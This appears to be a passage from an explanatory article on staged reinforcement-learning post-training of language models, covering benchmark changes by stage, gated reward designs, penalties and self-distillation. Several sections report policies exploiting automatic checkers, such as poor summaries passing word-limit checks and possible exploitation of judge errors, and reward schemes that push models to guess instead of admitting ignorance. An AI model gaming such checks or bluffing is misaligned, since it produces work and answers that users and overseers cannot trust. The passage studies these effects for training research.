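| IFEval | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.2 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 38.5 |

The preference stage caused by far the largest loss, 20.8 points on IFEval. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 13.6 points at the same stage. Wang and colleagues attribute this to prompts that resembled those in IFEval and a reward model that scored responses in ways that conflict with strict instructions. The next stage more than made up the loss.

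After that, the model mostly kept its earlier skills. The instruction stage lowered scores by 3.6 points in chat, 2.8 in mathematics and 1.4 in contest programming, and the later stages reversed the losses in mathematics and programming. Chat finished 4.1 points below its peak but 14.1 above where it started. The mathematics stage slightly improved coding, and the coding stage did not hurt mathematics. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the smaller changes to noise in the evaluation and the choice of checkpoint.

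Much like Shenfeld and colleagues, they say the policy resists forgetting because it trains on its own responses. They add that the tasks' rewards largely agree, since all of them favour accurate answers without padding. Forgetting becomes more likely when rewards conflict on similar prompts, for example if one favours brevity and another detailed working. The scores don't show how a model trained on all the tasks at once would have done.

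### A preference reward that improved code

The preference stage raised the LiveCodeBench score by 10.6 points, although its prompts contained no contest programming. This seems to conflict with the earlier evidence that training on a learned reward can harm coding performance.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to shorter and less repetitive reasoning. Their reward model normally received only the final answer. If the policy never finished its reasoning, the reward model received the unfinished text instead and usually gave it a low score. Training therefore taught the policy to finish within the length limit, which also helps on hard programming problems. Part of the gain may come from better use of the available length rather than better programming.

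The team also avoided using the reward model on problems it could not score reliably. They removed mathematics and contest programming from the preference stage and drew the remaining prompts from the reward model's training data. In early experiments, leaving the mathematics prompts in lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%. Prompts unlike the reward model's training data often destabilised training or even made it collapse.

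A learned reward can therefore improve performance on code as long as it is not used to score code. The 2% drop is small and comes from an early experiment, but that experiment is one of the few that compare training with and without preference scores on mathematics.

### Where passing the check is not enough

The instruction stage provided the clearest evidence against using a verifiable reward alone. When Wang and colleagues rewarded responses only for meeting checkable instructions, chat quality fell, because a badly written summary received the full reward if it kept to the word limit.

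For the models that always reason, they combined the two signals:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(\hat{r}) & \text{if the response meets the instructions} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *r̂* is the reward model's score, standardised within the group, and the logistic function σ maps it to a number between 0 and 1. Like CGPO's product, this rule gives a failing response no reward, however well it reads, but it always gives a passing response at least 1.

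If every passing response earned an extra 1, the fluent pass in a group like the four invented answers would earn 1.73 and the clumsy pass 1.27. The group average would be 0.75, so the clumsy pass would score 0.52 above average, compared with 0.075 below average under the plain product. The extra 1 also changes which of the two hypothetical policies has the higher average reward. The one that passes 80% of the time would average 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.20, and the other 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08.

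With the combined reward, the Arena-Hard score still fell by 3.6 points on the smaller model and 2.9 on the larger one. The published stage results include no run with the checker alone, so it isn't clear how much the reward model reduced the drop.

A second 8-billion-parameter model could answer with or without reasoning first. The researchers kept the checker as its only reward but switched reasoning off during the instruction stage. Its Arena-Hard score fell by 2.1 points, and its IFEval score improved even with reasoning switched back on. They suspect that the model writes fewer poor responses with reasoning off, so it has fewer chances to exploit the checker. If that is right, the preference score matters less when the model rarely produces bad responses that pass the checker.

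A verifiable reward captures more of what the user wants in some tasks than in others. The final answer is most of what the user wants from a mathematics problem, but the word count is only a small part of what they want from a short summary. Consistent with this, Leng and colleagues found that dropping the secondary rewards helped mathematics and hurt writing.

### Penalties, missing checks and guessing

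Wang and colleagues also found that a penalty can be harmful when every answer in a group is wrong. To stop the model from switching languages mid-reasoning, they gave responses that did so a reward of −1 in mathematics. The same penalty made results worse in code, so they used 0 there.

A small example illustrates their probable explanation. Suppose the policy writes eight programs, all of them wrong, and two of them switch languages. If switching earns a reward of −1, the average is −0.25 and the other six programs get a positive advantage of 0.25 before scaling, so the update makes wrong programs more likely. If switching earns 0, all eight rewards are equal and the group has no effect on the update. A correct program that switches languages still loses its reward, as it would after failing a judge in CGPO.

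Some tasks have a check that takes too many resources to run. Testing a bug fix, for example, means setting up the project's whole software environment for each attempt. Wang and colleagues instead had a 72-billion-parameter language model judge whether the proposed fix did the same thing as the human one, and used its probability of "yes" as the reward. The model in the table gained 5.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, and its other scores there changed by less than a point. This stage is not RLVR in the strict sense, because the reward comes from another model's output rather than from running the code.

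Rewarding only correct answers also discourages a model from admitting that it doesn't know. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists this among the side effects it calls the RLVR tax, along with poor calibration, drift from instructions, and greater safety and privacy risks from long reasoning. The reward encourages guessing because "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average. If admitting ignorance earned 0.3, guessing would earn more on average only when the chance of success was above 30%. Some recipes include a separate reward for well-judged refusals.

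Tülu 3's small losses on TruthfulQA and safety are consistent with such a tax, but could have other causes. A constraint would help only if a judge checked for the relevant behaviour. CGPO's mathematics judge also counts an honest "I don't know" as a failure.

### Recovering lost skills by distillation

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the order of the stages for a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. They trained it on checkable instructions first, without a reward model, and accepted the damage to chat because a later preference stage could repair it.

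The model kept its instruction-following skill under the new order. Its score on IFBench, a benchmark of checkable instructions, was reported as 83.1% for the instruction stage and 82.9% at the end of all training. But Wang and colleagues had got much worse results when they tried putting the instruction stage before the preference stage on their 8-billion-parameter model. The teams used different supervised data and different kinds of reward model, and Yang and colleagues conclude that no single order suits every model.

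Their recipe also mixes tasks where mixing seems safe. A short stage of about 70 steps combined multiple-choice science questions, tool use and structured output, which have similar response lengths and checking times. The researchers saw no losses on their benchmarks.

Still, the model's skills drifted as the number of stages grew. Some training with verifiable rewards shortened its reasoning, which could hurt its performance in mathematics, and preference training sometimes weakened instruction following. Yang and colleagues corrected this with a distillation stage, in which the model learned from three of its own earlier checkpoints. The mathematics teacher was the supervised model from before any reinforcement learning, the chat teacher had gone through preference training, and the third teacher had completed the instruction and mixed-task stages.

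The current model, as the student, writes a response to each prompt, and the teacher for that domain scores every token:

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Here *y_t* is the token and *s_t* is the prompt plus the response text before that token. If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the advantage is ln 3, or 1.10, and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it only 5%, the advantage is −1.39. GRPO instead gives every token in a response the same advantage.

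This distillation is the KL penalty of ordinary RLHF used on its own, except that the trainer measures distance from the best available checkpoint for each domain instead of from one common starting model. Yang and colleagues had removed the KL penalty from their reinforcement learning, so distillation brings back a limit on drift in another form.

In a test on mathematics prompts alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, matching the teacher. The teacher was the supervised model, so the training stages between it and the start of distillation had apparently lowered the score by about two points. GRPO reached 91.0% after 25 steps from the same starting point.

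On a newer version of Arena-Hard, 52 steps of distillation raised the score on hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 and the creative writing score from 40.6 to 71.0. Preference training took 160 steps to reach 80.7 and 71.2. The comparison is biased towards distillation because its step count excludes the preference training that produced the teacher.

Distillation protects only skills the developer measures. Yang and colleagues chose teachers by their scores in each group of benchmarks, so a skill that no benchmark covers could decline without anyone picking a teacher to restore it.

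The finished model beats NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano, which comes from the same pre-trained model, on nearly every test. It scores 87.2% to Nemotron's 68.3% on LiveCodeBench, and 92.4% to 89.1% on AIME 2025. Yang and colleagues credit their sequence of stages and the distillation. But their supervised fine-tuning was different too, so we can't separate these causes by comparing the two models.

### What became of CGPO

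CGPO's central rule, that a secondary score counts only once a response has passed, has become common. Leng and colleagues describe gating as a standard reward design and cite several papers from 2026 that use a second reward only to rank correct responses. Those designs may not have come from CGPO, since the idea is simple enough for several groups to have reached it independently.

Meta's later work has gone in other directions. *Think Smarter not Harder* (2025) is about adapting how much a model reasons to the cost of inference. In *Rubric-Based Benchmarking and Reinforcement Learning for Advancing LLM Instruction Following*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) propose RIFL, a method for complex instructions that run over several turns. Three of the CGPO paper's authors also worked on RIFL. The method generates a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response, and uses a language model fine-tuned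 to check responses against it. It improved the score by 6.7 points on the team's own benchmark of more than 1,600 prompts.

RIFL extends checking to instructions too complex for a script to verify. Like CGPO's language-model judges, its checker can make mistakes that a policy might learn to exploit. These mistakes could matter more in RIFL because the rubric supplies the reward.

No primary source appears to confirm that Meta used CGPO to train a released Llama model.
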